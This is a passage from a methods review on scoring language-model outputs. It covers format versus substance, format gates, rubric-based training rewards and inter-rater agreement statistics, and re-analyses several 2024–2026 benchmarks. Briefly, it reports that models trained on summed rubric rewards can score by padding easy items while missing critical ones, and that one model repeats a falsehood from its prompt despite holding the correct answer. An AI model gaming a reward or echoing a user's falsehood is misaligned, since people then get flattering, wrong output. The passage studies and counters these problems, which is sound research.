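PASTA, an earlier steering method, raised format accuracy by nearly 20 points but lowered task accuracy by 20. The average of the two stayed at about 81, so an equal-weight score would not have shown either change. Kang and Kim's summary figure, an average of seven scores from three benchmarks, even rose from 70.0 to 71.0. Strict formatting doesn't have to lower task accuracy, though, since both rates rose when the prompt included worked examples.

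The published rates do not include the share of outputs that were right on both counts. That share could be anywhere from 61.9 to 79.2 percent without steering, and from 61.6 to 62.7 percent with tuned PASTA. The unsteered model's share could therefore be anywhere from 0.8 points lower to 17.6 points higher than the steered model's.

The gap can also run the other way, with good content in broken formatting. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, had five models pull facts such as sample sizes and study populations out of 52 research articles. Before scoring the answers, they ran a rescue step in which a program, and then a language model, repaired malformed output. They also recorded how much output was broken beforehand. When the models read one article at a time, Qwen 3.5 9B had 65.4 percent broken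 output and MiniMax-M2.5 had 3.1 percent. After the rescue, Qwen scored 66.6 on the simplest questions about each study and MiniMax 43.4. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the extracted facts were right with how many of the available facts the model found.)

A format gate would have rejected most of Qwen's output, usually because the model had labelled the list "result" or "data" when the prompt asked for "answers". Tan and colleagues call format compliance "orthogonal" to answer quality, but five models are weak evidence for that, and Gemma 4, the only model with no broken output, also gave the best answers on questions that linked several variables. Their count of broken output also includes empty lists under the correct label, which were the main fault when models read all the articles in a field at once. An editor couldn't repair an empty list without going back to the articles,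 so under the hospital rubric it would be a fault of substance rather than format.

The third study compares two responses to the same question instead of scoring one response twice. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked models for the right answer and then, separately, for a deliberately different one, such as a wrong option or double the correct number. These instructions concern content, not layout, so the study bears more on instruction following in general than on formatting compliance. Its failure rate is the share of questions where the model gave the correct answer when told not to, counting only questions it had answered correctly when asked to.

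On a reading test for middle-school students, the smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, answered 70.2 percent correctly and had a 95.7 percent failure rate in following the instruction. The largest, with 27 billion, answered 95.0 percent correctly and had a 4.2 percent failure rate. Accuracy and compliance did not always improve together. The 2-billion model was 11 points more accurate than the smallest but slightly worse at following the instruction. On one arithmetic set, accuracy rose from 78 percent for the 9-billion model to 97 percent for the largest, but the failure rate also rose, from 5.2 to 17.7 percent.

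The arithmetic failure rates are probably too low, because a model that tries to double the answer and gets it wrong has not repeated the original number, so the measure does not count it as a failure. Still, the conditional form is useful for human ratings. In the table above, 63 percent of Y's accurate summaries meet the format, against 88 percent of X's, which shows how well each model follows the rules when it has the facts right.

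### Matching the rule to the purpose

When a rating is meant to measure ability, a formatting slip should not erase a right answer, so substance needs its own score. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, a program matches answers to the key by position, so one missing line can turn a row of right answers into zeros. Light clean-up of the output raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0, gains of about 14 points that reflect layout rather than linguistic ability.

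Clean-up does not always recover a correct answer. *The Format Tax* (2026) compares models' reasoning with and without structured output. When the structure failed to parse, the researchers searched the text for an answer. On maths problems this still missed right answers in unfamiliar markup, so they switched to a judge model. A human rater can read the response directly, provided the guideline says to ignore its layout.

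Responses that nobody can score also need a rule. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot test of finding evidence, reports format and content separately. In its second episode, only 26 of 40 outputs were valid JSON as they stood, but the researchers could score 37 for content. They left out the other three, which makes the average content score about 8 percent higher than if they had counted them as zeros. Two of those three were readable JSON that cited nonexistent evidence items, which is a content failure and should count in the content score.

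A buyer deciding whether to accept a deliverable needs a yes or no, and good work in one place may not make up for a serious fault in another. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday jobs, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A judge model scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and an output in the wrong format gets zero for every part. To pass, the work needs a weighted average of at least 85 percent and no part below 3. Without the second condition, work with nine parts scored 5 and one scored 2 would pass with an average of 4.7. In the tests, 32.3 percent of runs passed.

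The average in that rule still assumes that the steps between scores are equal, and the rubrics describe only levels 1, 3 and 5. The format gate suits an automated test better than a ward. On a ward, the two-by-two table can serve as a list of actions: accept A, reformat B, and send C and D back for correction.

**Feeding a program.** A gate on format is the natural choice when software must read the response, for the same reason Singh and colleagues gave unreadable JSON no credit for content. The gate should match the system people will run. If that system has a repair step like the one Tan and colleagues used, the gate should come after it, and most of Qwen's mislabelled lists would then pass.

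Using format only as a tie-breaker works well for choosing a draft that a person will edit anyway. This rule always ranks B above C, and when two drafts are equal in substance, it selects the one that needs less tidying.

A scoring rule used as a training reward has to hold up as the model learns to raise its score. The usual reward uses the same arithmetic as a HealthBench score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can then miss a critical item and make up the points on easier ones. In the hospital example with equal weights, a model gets 0.5 for writing three short bullets, whatever they contain, and writing bullets is much easier to learn than finding causes.

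For that reason, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, calculate the reward by multiplying the weighted sum by a content gate and a format gate, each worth 0 or 1. The content gate is 0 if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The format gate is 0 for faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages, which are more serious than a missing bullet. Their method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across three sets of training data, but it also changed how the criteria were checked, so the gates may account for only part of the gain.

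Gates can remove useful feedback during training. Yu and colleagues sample eight responses to each prompt and reward each one relative to the group's average. If all eight fail a gate, they all score zero, and the rewards don't show which came closest to passing. The model would therefore learn very little from a strict gate on a rule it almost never meets.

### The case for one combined judgment

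Separate scores can miss faults in how the content is arranged within the format. For example, a three-bullet hospital summary could put the event, the cause and the outcome in its first bullet and repeat them in the other two. It would earn a 5 for substance and a yes on both format items, even though it isn't a good summary.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPC-Bench*, make this argument about answers to questions on research papers. Suppose the ideal answer contains five points, A to E, and a model gives the first four, three times each. Precision is 100 percent because everything the model says is right, and recall is 80 percent because it covers four of the five points. The repetition doesn't affect the F1 score, which is 88.9 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply a similar measure of correctness and completeness by a conciseness score. This lowers GPT-5's score from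 68.2 to 37.5.

Unlike a weighted sum, multiplication makes padding take away a share of the answer's value, so the same padding takes more points from a good answer than from a bad one. But like a single mark, the product doesn't show what caused a score. Claude 4, working from text, and Gemini 2.5, working from page images, both end up at about 24, although Claude's answers were much more correct and complete (58.5 against 47.0) and Gemini's were more concise.

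The padding example is an argument for adding a conciseness score, which Chen and colleagues did collect. They also found that a judge model agreed slightly better with people when it scored each quality separately than when it scored them together (0.841 against 0.835 on an average of three agreement measures). The people in that comparison chose the more correct and complete of two answers of similar length, so the result is weak evidence about whether readers mind padding as much as the formula implies.

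A single overall judgment is easier to justify when nobody can specify in advance how to combine the scores. One of the two methods in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a judge model the whole rubric and asks for one overall score, which avoids setting weights by hand. Mazeika and colleagues took the same approach with human raters, who made an overall judgment.

Raters can give both separate scores and an overall mark if the overall mark comes last. When a summary gets a 5, two yeses and a poor overall mark, the rater has noticed something the rubric does not cover, and a short written reason will usually show what it is.

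## How agreement is calculated, and why scales are hard to compare

A combined score can only be as repeatable as the ratings behind it. Measured agreement depends on the raters, the number of levels in the scale, the formula researchers use, and the share of good responses. Raters may therefore be no more consistent on a yes/no item with an agreement of 0.72 than on a three-level scale with 0.53.

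### From percent agreement to kappa

Suppose two raters judge how well each of 100 hospital summaries explains the incident, on a scale of met, partial and not met.

| | Rater 2: met | Rater 2: partial | Rater 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: met | 40 | 6 | 1 | 47 |
| Rater 1: partial | 6 | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| Rater 1: not met | 1 | 8 | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 47 | 24 | 29 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which both raters chose the same level, here (40 + 10 + 20) / 100, or 70 percent.

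Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement, and *e* is the agreement expected if each rater had used each level as often as they actually did, but at random. The two raters' shares for each level are multiplied together and the products are added, so *e* is 0.47² + 0.24² + 0.29² = 0.363. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.363) / (1 − 0.363), or 0.53. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

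This formula counts a clash between "met" and "not met" as no worse than one between "met" and "partial". Quadratic-weighted kappa numbers the levels 1, 2 and 3 and squares the gap between the two ratings, so a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one:

κ (quadratic) = 1 − *G* / *H*

*G* is the average squared gap between the raters' scores, and *H* is the average squared gap expected by chance. The raters were one level apart on 28 summaries and two levels apart on 2, so *G* = (28 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 100 = 0.36. *H* is 1.455, which gives a quadratic kappa of 0.75. Linear-weighted kappa uses the gap instead of its square and gives 0.65.

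Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form: 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) shows how it handles any number of raters and missing ratings. Alpha estimates chance agreement from all raters' ratings pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own distribution of ratings. In one example, two observers agree on six of ten yes/no items, but alpha is only 0.095 because 14 of their 20 answers fall in the same category, which makes agreement by chance likely.

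Researchers also have to choose how alpha measures the distance between two ratings. Krippendorff works through a table in which four observers rate 12 items on a scale of 1 to 5, with seven ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if the steps between them are treated as equal. For the hospital summaries, the label version gives 0.53 and the rank version gives 0.76. The rank version bases the distance between two levels on how many ratings fall at and between them, so unlike quadratic kappa, it doesn't assume equal steps.

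### The same ratings on two levels

Now suppose the researchers decide that three levels are too many and merge "partial" with one of its neighbours.

| Treatment of "partial" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Separate level | 70% | 0.53 unweighted, 0.75 quadratic |
| Counts as failure | 86% | 0.72 |
| Counts as success | 82% | 0.56 |

Someone who prefers binary scales could report that kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.72 after the merger, while someone who prefers ordinal scales could report that it fell from 0.75 to 0.56. Both would have calculated kappa correctly from the same judgements by the same two raters.

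Merging levels can raise or lower kappa in other data too. In *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, Warrens (2010) proved that, except in trivial tables, any table with three or more categories has at least one merger that raises unweighted kappa and at least one that lowers it. In the paper's example, each parent in 200 pairs chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa was 0.492 with all three descriptions and 0.308, 0.524 or 0.560 with two merged, depending on which two.

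The proof covers every possible merger, including some that make no sense on an ordered scale. For the hospital summaries, combining "met" with "not met" and leaving "partial" on its own lowers unweighted kappa to 0.23, while both sensible mergers raise it.

Sensible mergers of rating categories can also lower kappa. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, uses the ratings of two pathologists who sorted 118 tissue slides into five levels, from negative to invasive cancer. Unweighted kappa on the five levels is about 0.50. Merging them into two gives 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 or 0.66, depending on where the scale is cut. The pathologists agreed much better on whether a slide was negative (0.78) than on whether a cancer had begun to invade (0.46).

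That paper also shows that linear-weighted kappa is a weighted average of the kappas from all the possible cuts, with each cut weighted by 1 − *e*. For the hospital summaries, the cuts give kappas of 0.72 and 0.56, with weights of 0.498 and 0.412, and the weighted average is the 0.65 calculated earlier. A linear kappa for an ordinal scale therefore describes a typical cut, so it is easier to relate to a yes/no item than a quadratic kappa is.

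All these calculations regroup existing ratings, so they can't show how the raters would have answered a yes/no question, which would have forced them to decide whether each partial explanation was good enough. Some of their ten agreements on "partial" might have become disagreements.

### Why more levels change the result

Finer scales make exact matches rarer, so unweighted kappa usually falls as levels are added. Quadratic kappa usually rises. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that this rise can be expected under a broad range of conditions, while linear kappa appears less sensitive to the number of levels.

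Kappa can change with the scale even when the raters' underlying impressions are equally consistent. For example, two raters might have impressions that follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8. If each rater passes the better half of the responses, kappa is about 0.59. Weighting makes no difference with only two levels. If they instead use a very fine scale, quadratic kappa approaches 0.80 because most disagreements become tiny compared with the length of the scale, while unweighted kappa approaches zero because the raters almost never choose exactly the same value.

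Quadratic kappa can also fail to reflect agreement in the middle of a scale. Warrens (2012), *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, compares three tables of ratings that differ only in how often both raters chose the middle of three levels (0, 21 or 71 times). Agreement rises from 45 to 68 to 84 percent and linear kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.54, but quadratic kappa stays at 0.50. This happens on scales with an odd number of levels when one rater's scores are distributed symmetrically, for example with as many 1s as 3s on a three-level scale. Warrens recommends linear kappa for anyone who wants to report a single figure. On a three-level scale, the problem affects the "partial" ratings, which a binary scale lacks.

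### When nearly every response passes

Formatting rules raise a different problem because models follow many of them most of the time. Suppose two raters check whether 100 summaries have exactly three bullets. They both pass 90, both fail 2, and disagree on 8, with each rater failing 4 that the other passes.

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 summaries. But each rater passes 94 percent of them, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is only 0.29. If both raters had passed 46 summaries, both had failed another 46, and they had disagreed on the same 8, agreement would still be 92 percent but kappa would be 0.84.

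Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, shows how this prevalence problem arises even when the raters' skill stays the same. If two raters each correctly judge 90 percent of good responses and 90 percent of bad ones, and make mistakes independently, they agree 82 percent of the time whatever the share of good responses. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.64 when half the responses are good and 0.25 when 95 percent are.

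Gwet regards the drop as a defect of kappa, but it also reflects a change that users of the ratings need to know about. A "fail" has become poor evidence that a response is bad, even though the raters are as skilled as before. When 95 percent of responses are good, each of these raters fails 14 percent of all responses, and about two-thirds of those failures are mistakes.

Kappa can rise slightly when one rater is stricter than the other. If the same rater were stricter on all 8 disputed summaries, kappa would be 0.31 instead of 0.29. Alpha would stay at 0.29 because it pools both raters' ratings.

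Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes/no item:

AC1 = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the average share of responses that the two raters pass. Gwet assumes that raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. If guesses are like coin tosses, the raters will agree on half of those responses. Gwet estimates the share of responses that involve guessing as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when raters pass half the responses and close to 0 when they pass nearly all. The value of *e* is half of that share. For the bullet check, *e* is 0.113 and AC1 is 0.91. For the balanced set of summaries, AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa.

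In Gwet's simulations, 95 percent of cases belonged to one category and each rater guessed on 5 percent of cases. Kappa was 32 to 39 percent below the true reliability, and AC1 was less than 1 percent below it. But the simulated raters chose either category with equal probability when they guessed, and were otherwise always correct. A bored rater checking for bullet points is more likely to answer "yes" every time than to answer at random.

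AC1 does badly with raters like that. If two people each pass 94 percent of summaries at random, they agree on 89 percent. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is 0.87 because AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is how often two such raters would disagree. Gwet's own example of the problem has 125 cases and 94.4 percent agreement, with a kappa just below zero. The raters never agreed on a negative case, so a low kappa isn't absurd if the purpose of the rating is to find negative cases.

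For the bullet check, the plain counts are more useful than either coefficient. Each rater failed 6 summaries, and only 2 of those were the same. With so few failures, kappa is also unstable. It would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54 if each rater had also failed one of the summaries that only the other had failed. Researchers can add more responses that break the rule, but kappa will then describe agreement on that altered sample, not on the model's everyday output.

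Verbal labels for agreement hide the difference between coefficients. On the scale of Landis and Koch, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 (moderate) and an AC1 of 0.757 (substantial). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the bands to AC1, because kappa and AC1 aren't comparable. It also describes AC2, a weighted version of AC1 for ordinal scales.

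These problems affect comparisons between substance and format as much as comparisons between scales. If substance has a quadratic kappa of 0.75 and bullets have a kappa of 0.29, the gap could come entirely from the weighting and from how rarely models get the bullets wrong, so it doesn't necessarily mean that raters have trouble counting bullets.

### What a cut throws away

A yes/no item can produce high agreement but lose detail. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates how much a correlation shrinks when researchers split a graded measure into two categories. Suppose ratings of substance have a correlation of *r* with the time an editor needs to correct each summary. If both follow a normal distribution and the researchers split the ratings at the mean, the correlation falls to 0.798*r*, and the ratings account for only 64 percent as much of the variation in editing time.

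With a correlation of 0.30 and 80 summaries, a study using graded ratings would have a 78 percent chance of detecting the relationship, compared with 57 percent after the split. Graded ratings would give the same 57 percent chance with only 50 summaries, so the split is equivalent to discarding 30 summaries. For an 80 percent chance, the researchers would need 84 summaries with graded ratings and 133 after the split.

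The farther from the mean analysts split a scale, the more responses they need. A cut one standard deviation away, which puts about 84 percent of responses on one side, raises the required number by about 130 percent. Cohen specifically criticises analysts who separate the top level of a scale from the rest, for example by counting only 5s as a pass.

Cohen argues that such a split leaves the original rating errors in place and adds a new error by treating all the responses on each side as equal. He is answering a defence people sometimes make, that the original scale was too crude to justify its extra levels. How much the split weakens a correlation depends on the data. Cohen expected the correlations that remain after a split to be 1 to 15 percent higher in practice than under an exact normal distribution, and accepted that a split can even increase a correlation in very unusual data.

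When researchers split both variables at their means, Cohen puts the remaining correlation at 0.637*r*, which is like discarding 60 percent of the cases. This figure is accurate only for weak correlations, such as the 0.30 in Cohen's examples, so it can understate the correlation between two raters whose scores are both cut. If their original scores correlate at 0.8, it gives 0.51, while the exact value under a normal distribution is the 0.59 mentioned earlier. If their original scores are identical, cutting both at the same point leaves them identical, so the correlation stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.637.

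A yes/no item loses no detail when it checks for "exactly three bullets", because a summary either meets that requirement or doesn't. A single yes/no question about substance, though, would hide the difference between a summary with a vague cause and one with a false cause if both failed.

### Adding up yes/no items

Several yes/no items can restore the lost detail. For the hospital summary, four items could ask whether it gives the event, gives the correct cause, says what happened afterwards and contains no false statement. If each is worth one point, the total has five levels, from 0 to 4. Response A scores 4, a summary that leaves out the cause scores 3, and C, which gives the pharmacy label as the cause, scores 2. C loses two points for one error. This double penalty would normally be a flaw, but the guideline writer may want it here because it ranks a false cause below a missing one.

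Unequal weights give the total more levels. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) extends HealthBench's arithmetic to mixed rubrics in its software for judge models. An ordinal item can count toward the total with an intermediate value, such as 0.5 for "partial". If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault.

Adding items up also changes the agreement figures. Suppose two raters agree on each of four items 90 percent of the time, half the responses meet each item, and the items are independent of one another, as are the raters' disagreements. Kappa for each item is 0.80. For the total, exact agreement falls to 68 percent and unweighted kappa to 0.56, while quadratic kappa stays at 0.80. If good responses tend to meet several items at once, with a correlation of 0.3 between items, quadratic kappa for the total rises to about 0.89. A paper could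 report any of these measures for the same yes/no answers.

The total can also hide disagreement. If one rater fails a summary only on the cause and the other fails it only on what happened afterwards, both give it 3 points. Researchers have to calculate agreement for each item to find out which one needs rewording.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To compare how consistently people rate with two levels and with five, researchers need both sets of ratings to cover the same responses. Even two samples from the same model can contain different proportions of good responses, which can change kappa substantially. In the bullet check, kappa was 0.29 for one mix of responses and 0.84 for another, although raters agreed 92 percent of the time in both.

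The raters have to be comparable as well. Researchers can randomly assign each person to one scale, or have everyone use both scales at different times and vary which comes first. Without time between the two, someone who gave a summary a 3 may remember that score when answering yes or no. Both groups need the same training and the same access to the incident report.

Both scales also have to measure the same quality, with equally careful anchors. If the yes/no question concerns only the cause and the five-level scale covers the whole summary, the comparison is between two questions rather than two scales. The yes/no question has to specify whether a partial explanation counts as a yes, because leaving that to the raters would add disagreements caused by the wording.

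Researchers should choose the coefficient, its weights and any cut point before they see the ratings. Comparing quadratic-weighted kappa on a five-level scale with unweighted kappa on a two-level scale favors the five-level scale. Collapsing the five levels into two makes the scales comparable, but only at that cut point, and it loses the detail that the five levels were meant to capture. Rao and Callison-Burch caution against ranking item types by coefficients with different weights, because in their test a yes/no item had the highest exact accuracy while an ordinal item had the highest kappa.

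A fair comparison of scales also requires equal rater time. By Cohen's figures, a study that splits ratings into two categories needs 133 responses to match one with 84 graded responses. If a yes/no question recorded the same information as such a split, it would have to take less than about 63 percent of the time of a graded question to be more efficient. Four yes/no items might take longer than one rating from 1 to 5, so comparing their total with a single rating might also compare different amounts of work.

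Agreement doesn't show that ratings are valid, so a fair test also compares both sets of scores with something outside the rubric, such as whether a ward manager who reads the summary can correctly say what caused the incident. Publishing the full table of ratings also helps, because readers can use the nine counts for the hospital summaries to calculate kappa with any weights and at any cutoff. They couldn't do that from "70 percent agreement" or "a kappa of 0.75".

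## Controlled comparisons of binary and ordinal scales

Researchers have rarely met all the conditions for a fair comparison. Some replaced a single overall score with a list of yes/no questions, which changes the question as well as the scale. Others collected ratings on three or more levels and merged the levels afterwards, so no rater had to make a yes/no decision.

### A list of yes/no questions against one overall score

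The largest reported gain from binary answers comes from *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models follow instructions. The test breaks each instruction into requirements, with a yes/no question for each. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether each review is one sentence long, and whether the summary captures the main points.

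A model's overall score is the number of requirements it meets divided by the number of requirements in all the instructions. An instruction with eight requirements therefore counts four times as much as one with two.

To compare this method with ordinary scoring, three experts in language technology judged five models' responses to 50 instructions, half easy and half hard. They first scored each response from 1 (entirely irrelevant) to 5 (entirely accurate, detailed and in line with the request), and then answered the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues converted each expert's judgements under both methods into a win, loss or tie for each pair of models. Agreement between the experts on these outcomes, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters), was much higher with the yes/no questions.

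| Instructions | Score from 1 to 5 | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 easy | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| 25 hard | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All 50 | 0.284 | 0.532 |

The paper's introduction describes the benefit as greatest on the hard instructions, but the table shows a gain of 0.30 on the easy ones and 0.19 on the hard ones.

The number of levels is only one possible cause of the gain. The yes/no questions also specified what to check, whereas the descriptions of levels 1 to 5 mention relevance, accuracy and detail without explaining how to treat a broken rule. If a model writes ten good hotel reviews but one has two sentences, one expert might call that a slight error and give a 4, while another might give a 3 because the prompt was explicit. With the list of questions, both would count sentences and mark one "no" out of eight. Under the guideline, any deviation from a requirement, however minor,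 means "no".

Adding up several answers can also raise agreement, because some of the raters' random errors cancel out. But agreement rose less for the hard instructions, which averaged 6.3 questions each, than for the easy ones, which averaged 2.7. If canceling errors were the main cause, it should have risen more. However, a longer list also gives raters more chances to turn a tie into a narrow win, which would lower kappa, so the smaller gain doesn't rule this cause out.

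The order of the two tasks is also a problem. Qin and colleagues always put the 1-to-5 score first so that the yes/no questions would not influence it. This protected the overall scores, but the experts then answered the yes/no questions about responses they had already read and judged. Some of the extra agreement may have come from the second reading. Randomly assigning half the experts to start with the yes/no questions would have shown how much.

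*TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook et al., 2024) partly separates the effect of a checklist from that of a binary scale. Raters gave each response an overall score, some with the help of a checklist generated by a language model. Agreement between raters was 0.194 without the checklist and 0.256 with it. This suggests that a list of requirements helps even when the final score is not binary, although the increase was small and agreement remained low.

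Breaking a judgement into smaller pieces can raise agreement on one criterion and lower it on another. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna and colleagues (2025) had physicians judge answers to 300 patient questions, either as a whole or sentence by sentence. Judging by sentence led to more agreement about correctness but less about relevance, which often depends on the rest of the answer. The same could apply to the hospital summary, where a rater can check each statement against the incident report but needs the whole summary to tell whether it covers the incident.

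Yes/no questions don't guarantee reliable rankings, either. Qin and colleagues gave the same questions to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, assigning three workers to each task. The workers' majority answer matched the experts' on 84 percent of the questions. But when the answers were added up to compare models, workers and experts agreed on the outcome of only 51.6 percent of the comparisons and picked opposite winners in 13.7 percent. When two models meet nearly the same number of requirements, one or two wrong answers can change the result.

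### Three levels merged into two

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the number of rating levels while keeping the criteria the same. They tested deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 prompts. People wrote and reviewed all 2,593 criteria, about 26 per prompt. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and a report can satisfy it, partially satisfy it or not satisfy it. As in HealthBench, the score is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive weights, except that a partially satisfied criterion counts for half its weight.

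Criteria with weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory, and a report that misses a positive one is inadequate. The rest are optional. The formula does not automatically reject a report that fails a mandatory criterion, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60 percent could reflect either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish.

For the two-level version, they counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" and called the result strict compliance. This rule is strict for positive criteria, but lenient for negative criteria if it applies to them too. Suppose a rubric for the hospital summary gives +5 for the correct cause, +3 for the outcome, +1 for explaining what a blood thinner does, and −5 for blaming something that was not at fault. The positive weights add up to 9.

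| Summary | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vague cause, everything else right | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| No cause, everything else right | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Everything right, but hints that a label was also to blame | 0.72 | 1.00 |

With two levels, a vague cause scores no better than a missing one, and the hint about the label, which partially satisfies the negative criterion, incurs no penalty. A guideline writer who merges levels should therefore decide separately for negative criteria whether "partial" counts as met or unmet.

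The three agents in the test ranked in the same order after the merger. Gemini's score fell from 67.7 to 61.5 percent, OpenAI's from 66.4 to 59.7 and Perplexity's from 56.6 to 48.7.

Nine experts judged the 303 reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of three judge models. They treated the experts' verdicts as correct and calculated macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three rating levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the ratings better at telling reports apart.

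Much of that difference would appear even if the judges had guessed. If a judge picks labels at random, using each as often as the experts do, its F1 score for a label is that label's share of the verdicts. The shares add up to 1, so the average is 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two. Guessing therefore produces a gap of 0.17, and the observed gap was about 0.19.

Correcting the scores for chance agreement, as kappa does, makes them comparable. The same calculation works for *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), another test of research agents. It also collected three-level verdicts, merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied", and found that people and judge models agreed more closely on two levels than on three.

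| Comparison of people with judge models | Three levels | Two levels | Three levels, above guessing | Two levels, above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, average | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Huang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

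The two-level version still scores higher in every row, by 0.08 to 0.28. People and judge models seem to disagree more about what counts as partially satisfied than about what counts as fully satisfied. But the gap depends heavily on the judge, and DeepSeek's is more than three times Gemini's. A judge model that uses the middle label differently from people would produce such a gap even if people agreed well with each other.

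Merging levels can only raise the percentage of matching verdicts or leave it unchanged, because two raters who agreed on three levels still agree after the merger, and some who disagreed may now agree. Measures of agreement that correct for chance can rise or fall, as the hospital example in the previous section showed.

### Examples help and machine rewriting hurts

The wording of the criteria also mattered. Sharma and colleagues removed the short examples from their criteria (such as the name of a relevant policy or study) and measured how closely a judge model matched human raters. Agreement was better with the examples, by 1.2 to 2.8 points on a two-level scale and 2.5 to 3.6 points on a three-level scale. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives slightly different ones and reports the larger gain on the two-level scale. The pattern in the table is plausible because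 examples can show where "partial" begins, a boundary that a two-level scale doesn't have.

They also had a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifications and examples. The match then fell by 19 to 22 points on the two-level scale, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. It fell by 15 to 19 points on the three-level scale. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

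The loss from rewriting was about as large as the raw difference between the two-level and three-level scales. Anyone who uses a language model to polish a guideline should check that each criterion still means the same thing. For example, the hospital item "Is every bullet point under 20 words?" might be rewritten as "Are the bullet points concise, for example under 20 words each?" The new version sounds more helpful, but it makes the limit only an example, so raters could reasonably pass a clear bullet of 23 words.

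### Agreement between people

All the macro F1 scores above measure agreement between people and models. Only a few studies report how well people agree with each other on such scales, and the smallest comes closest to a direct comparison.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model that sometimes repeats a falsehood from the prompt even though its internal activity also contains the right answer. They suppressed the falsehood inside the model and had two people label each of 25 new answers as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded, or already correct. They then merged the five labels into "corrected" and "not corrected". In an earlier round, one of the two raters was a language model.

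| Raters | Kappa, two labels | Kappa, five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| One person and one language model | 0.76 | 0.42 |

(One passage in the paper gives 0.45 for two people with five labels, but the abstract and two other passages give 0.54.)

Two labels did better than five in both rows, but the gap is smaller for the two people (0.14) than for the mixed pair (0.34). The language model had used only three of the five labels across 50 judgements, while one person used four and the other used all five. This supports the suspicion that comparisons with judge models exaggerate how much trouble people have with finer scales. However, the comparison is confounded because Davide and Collovà also renamed a label after the first round. Raters had misread "no regression" as "the answer did not get worse", when it was supposed to mean "the answer was right from the start".

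The difference in the two people's agreement between the two-label and five-label versions is also fragile. They agreed on 21 of the 25 answers with two labels and 17 with five. One more disagreement on the two-label version would have lowered its kappa from 0.68 to about 0.60. The five labels do not form a proper ordinal scale either, because "already correct" has no natural place between "corrected" and "degraded". Davide and Collovà attributed the unclear boundaries between the finer labels to the rubric and based their findings only on the two-label version.

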